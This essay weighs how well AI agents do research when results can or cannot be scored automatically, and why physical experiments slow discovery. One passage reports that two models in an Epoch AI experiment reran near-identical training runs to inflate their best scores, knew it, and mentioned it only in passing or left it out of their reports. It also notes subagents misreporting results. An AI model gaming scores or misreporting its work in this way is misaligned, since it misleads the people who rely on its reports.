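Agents do well when a computer can score each attempt quickly. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that beat the best human-written versions of a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, by more than 15%. A computer can time a kernel and check its output against a correct answer in seconds, so the agent can try many versions.

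A score is less useful when each attempt is slow and luck affects the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better method for the later stages of training. The researchers compared the results with a recent method from human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen that method, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips.

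Fable's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Sol had apparently built on existing methods rather than discovered anything new.

Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best score, which was partly luck. If luck alone varies a score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out.

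New runs would have exposed the exaggeration, because luck doesn't carry over from one set of runs to the next. The agents could have done those runs without a body. They had an outside signal, but they used it to make the work look better instead of to check whether it was better.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in training but still scored below it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

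### Research without a clear score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions whose answers no program could score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and more money for experiments. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data differs from what a model has learned to expect. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

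The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours and then argued that no solution existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

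The agents received plenty of criticism. Another copy of the model reviewed their drafts as a conference referee would, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. They were better at correcting small errors. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time.

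So the agents could usually repair a single step but not a whole project. Repairing steps doesn't help if the project is going in the wrong direction, because each step can already be correct.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced much the same failures, though Sol found a better dataset.

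### How wide is the gap?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The evidence for a gap is fairly good. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research problems, for which agents had to design their own experiments and measures of success. But the study by Kirgis and colleagues doesn't add independent support, because Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan co-wrote it.

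There is less evidence that the gap is growing. To show that, researchers would have to repeat the same open-ended tests with successive models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. For now, AI does moderately well on ordinary office work that people have to grade. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models Epoch AI's own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so part of any apparent gap may come from the tests.

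The forecast that software feedback would be enough has come true for some tasks, especially in mathematics and programming, but not for others. In open-ended research, the agents tested by the autumn of 2026 fell well short, though most were not the strongest models available by the end of the year.

### A body or a dependable judge?

Having a body would not have helped the agents notice that their datasets were too small. The human authors worked on the same questions at their keyboards, and nothing in the reviews concerned touch, movement or force. An enactivist might reply that people abandon a failing project because they have something at stake. That could be part of the explanation, but training can also reward an agent for abandoning a bad idea.

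To give that reward, developers need a judge that can tell good research from bad. Such a judge could guide an agent during a project, or score many finished projects so that training makes good decisions more likely. The reviewing agent had little success as a guide because the agents it reviewed didn't act on its criticism. It's unclear whether its scores would be useful for training. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

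A judge has to be very accurate when success is rare. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 papers, of which 50 are good. A judge that accepts 90% of good papers and 10% of bad ones accepts 45 good papers and 95 bad ones, so about two-thirds of the rewards go to bad papers. A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, so this problem hardly arises in formal mathematics.

Human experts are better judges, but they are slow. Reinforcement learning might require scoring 128 attempts at one question. If an expert needs two days to assess each paper, that would take 256 working days. Software tests can score 128 programs in minutes.

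Silver and Sutton would prefer to judge research by its consequences. By that standard, a new training method is good if it improves other people's models, whatever a reviewer thinks. Such consequences are hard to fake, but they may take months or years to appear and depend on many things besides the agent's work. The limit that Silver and Sutton say human judgement places on agents also doesn't explain the present failures, because the agents were far below the human reviewers' standard and could have gained a lot from their opinions before reaching that limit.

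Reliably checking the answer to a physical question often requires a physical test. For example, a materials laboratory can measure how strong a sample is by pulling on it until it breaks. The agent that proposed the material doesn't need to be present, because the laboratory runs the test.

### Why experiments take as long as they do

Even an agent with perfect judgement would have to wait for some answers. A test of whether a plant survives drought might take ten weeks, no matter who or what planned it. Silver and Sutton call this a possible "natural brake" on AI self-improvement, and give the example of a new drug, which needs real trials even if AI designed it. The brake is probably weaker for AI research, where most experiments run on computers.

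Let p be the share of a project's time that physical experiments take, and suppose that AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1/[p + (1 − p)/k].

If experiments take 40% of a project's time and AI speeds up the rest tenfold, the project goes only about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time, the speed-up would be only 2.5 times. Amodei's estimate amounts to a tenfold speed-up, which requires the remaining experiments to take no more than a tenth of the project's original time.

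AI could help meet this condition by choosing better experiments, but only up to a point. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds works and all of them look equally promising given what is known. A yes-or-no test of a mixture is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining compounds, so no agent can be sure of finding the right one with fewer than ten tests. A laboratory might run all ten at once on overlapping mixtures, if the compounds don't interfere with one another, but it would still have to wait as long as one test takes.

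A body wouldn't remove this limit either, since human biologists also have to wait for their cell cultures to grow. More robots would let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they wouldn't shorten an experiment whose length depends on biology.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Some scientists already notice the imbalance. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) reports that for 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, over the previous two years.

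*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists surveyed name physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. These figures fit the argument about physical limits but don't prove it. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Physical work also isn't the only late stage of research.

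Discovery can hold steady or even speed up while the backlog of untested ideas grows. If a laboratory can test four ideas a month and AI raises the number it thinks of from four to eight, 48 ideas will be waiting after a year, but the laboratory will make as many discoveries as before. If it also uses AI to pick the best ideas to test, and the share that turn out to be right rises from one in ten to one in five, it will make twice as many discoveries with the same backlog.

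Codreanu told Gamble that in fields such as computer science, the whole cycle of proposing and testing ideas can happen on a computer, given enough computing power and good data. In physical fields, checking a model's prediction often means doing the experiment. Automated laboratories can run some of these experiments, but James Zou of Stanford told Hall that they mostly handle certain kinds of chemistry and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

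Even so, 98% of the academic scientists who answered OpenAI's survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026, *Science at the Frontier*). But these scientists were already enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and a field can speed up by much less than tenfold. Liao and colleagues also caution that faster work on some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain slow.

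Some delays come from institutions rather than nature. Kapoor and colleagues accept that clinical trials delay new medicines, but ask whether better computer simulations and different rules could shorten the trials. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. If they are right, approving trials faster would help more than making an agent more capable, and giving the agent a body would help little.

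### Borrowing somebody else's senses

An agent without a body can get physical feedback from people, laboratories and robots. Suppose it is developing a cake recipe with a baker, who follows the instructions and reports that the cake is dry. The agent has learned something about this cake and this oven that it could not have learned from reading.

The report leaves out most of what happened. Let W be the reason the cake failed, E everything that happened in the kitchen and R the baker's report. If the agent learns about the kitchen only through the report, then

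I(W; R) ≤ I(W; E),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The report can't reveal more about the cause than the events did, and it usually reveals less. The baker may have felt that the batter was too thick but not thought it worth mentioning. If the agent suspects the batter, it can ask. If it doesn't, it has no reason to, like the agent that received half a table.

The report also comes too late to save this cake. A baker who feels the batter thicken can add milk straight away, whereas the agent can only change the next recipe. The delay wastes some flour and an afternoon here, but a patient could die if a surgical robot received feedback about a problem only in a report afterwards.

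The agent also has less control over what it finds out. A person who isn't sure whether a cake is done can press it, look again and try another spot. An agent has to ask the baker to do each of these, and the baker may get tired of the requests or press the wrong place. A laboratory instrument can repeat a measurement many times, but a badly calibrated thermometer will send the same wrong temperature to every agent that relies on it.

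Borrowing physical feedback from people and instruments has some advantages over having a body. One agent could receive results from hundreds of kitchens, and a faulty oven in one of them would stand out. It could also use instruments that measure things no person can feel, such as the level of carbon dioxide in a room. Recordings can also pass on physical experience. For example, one robot policy learned from recordings of other policies' failures.

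An agent that relies on people for feedback takes up their time. Hall reports that among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. An agent that proposes twice as many experiments may need twice as much human checking, unless it gets better at finding its own errors first.
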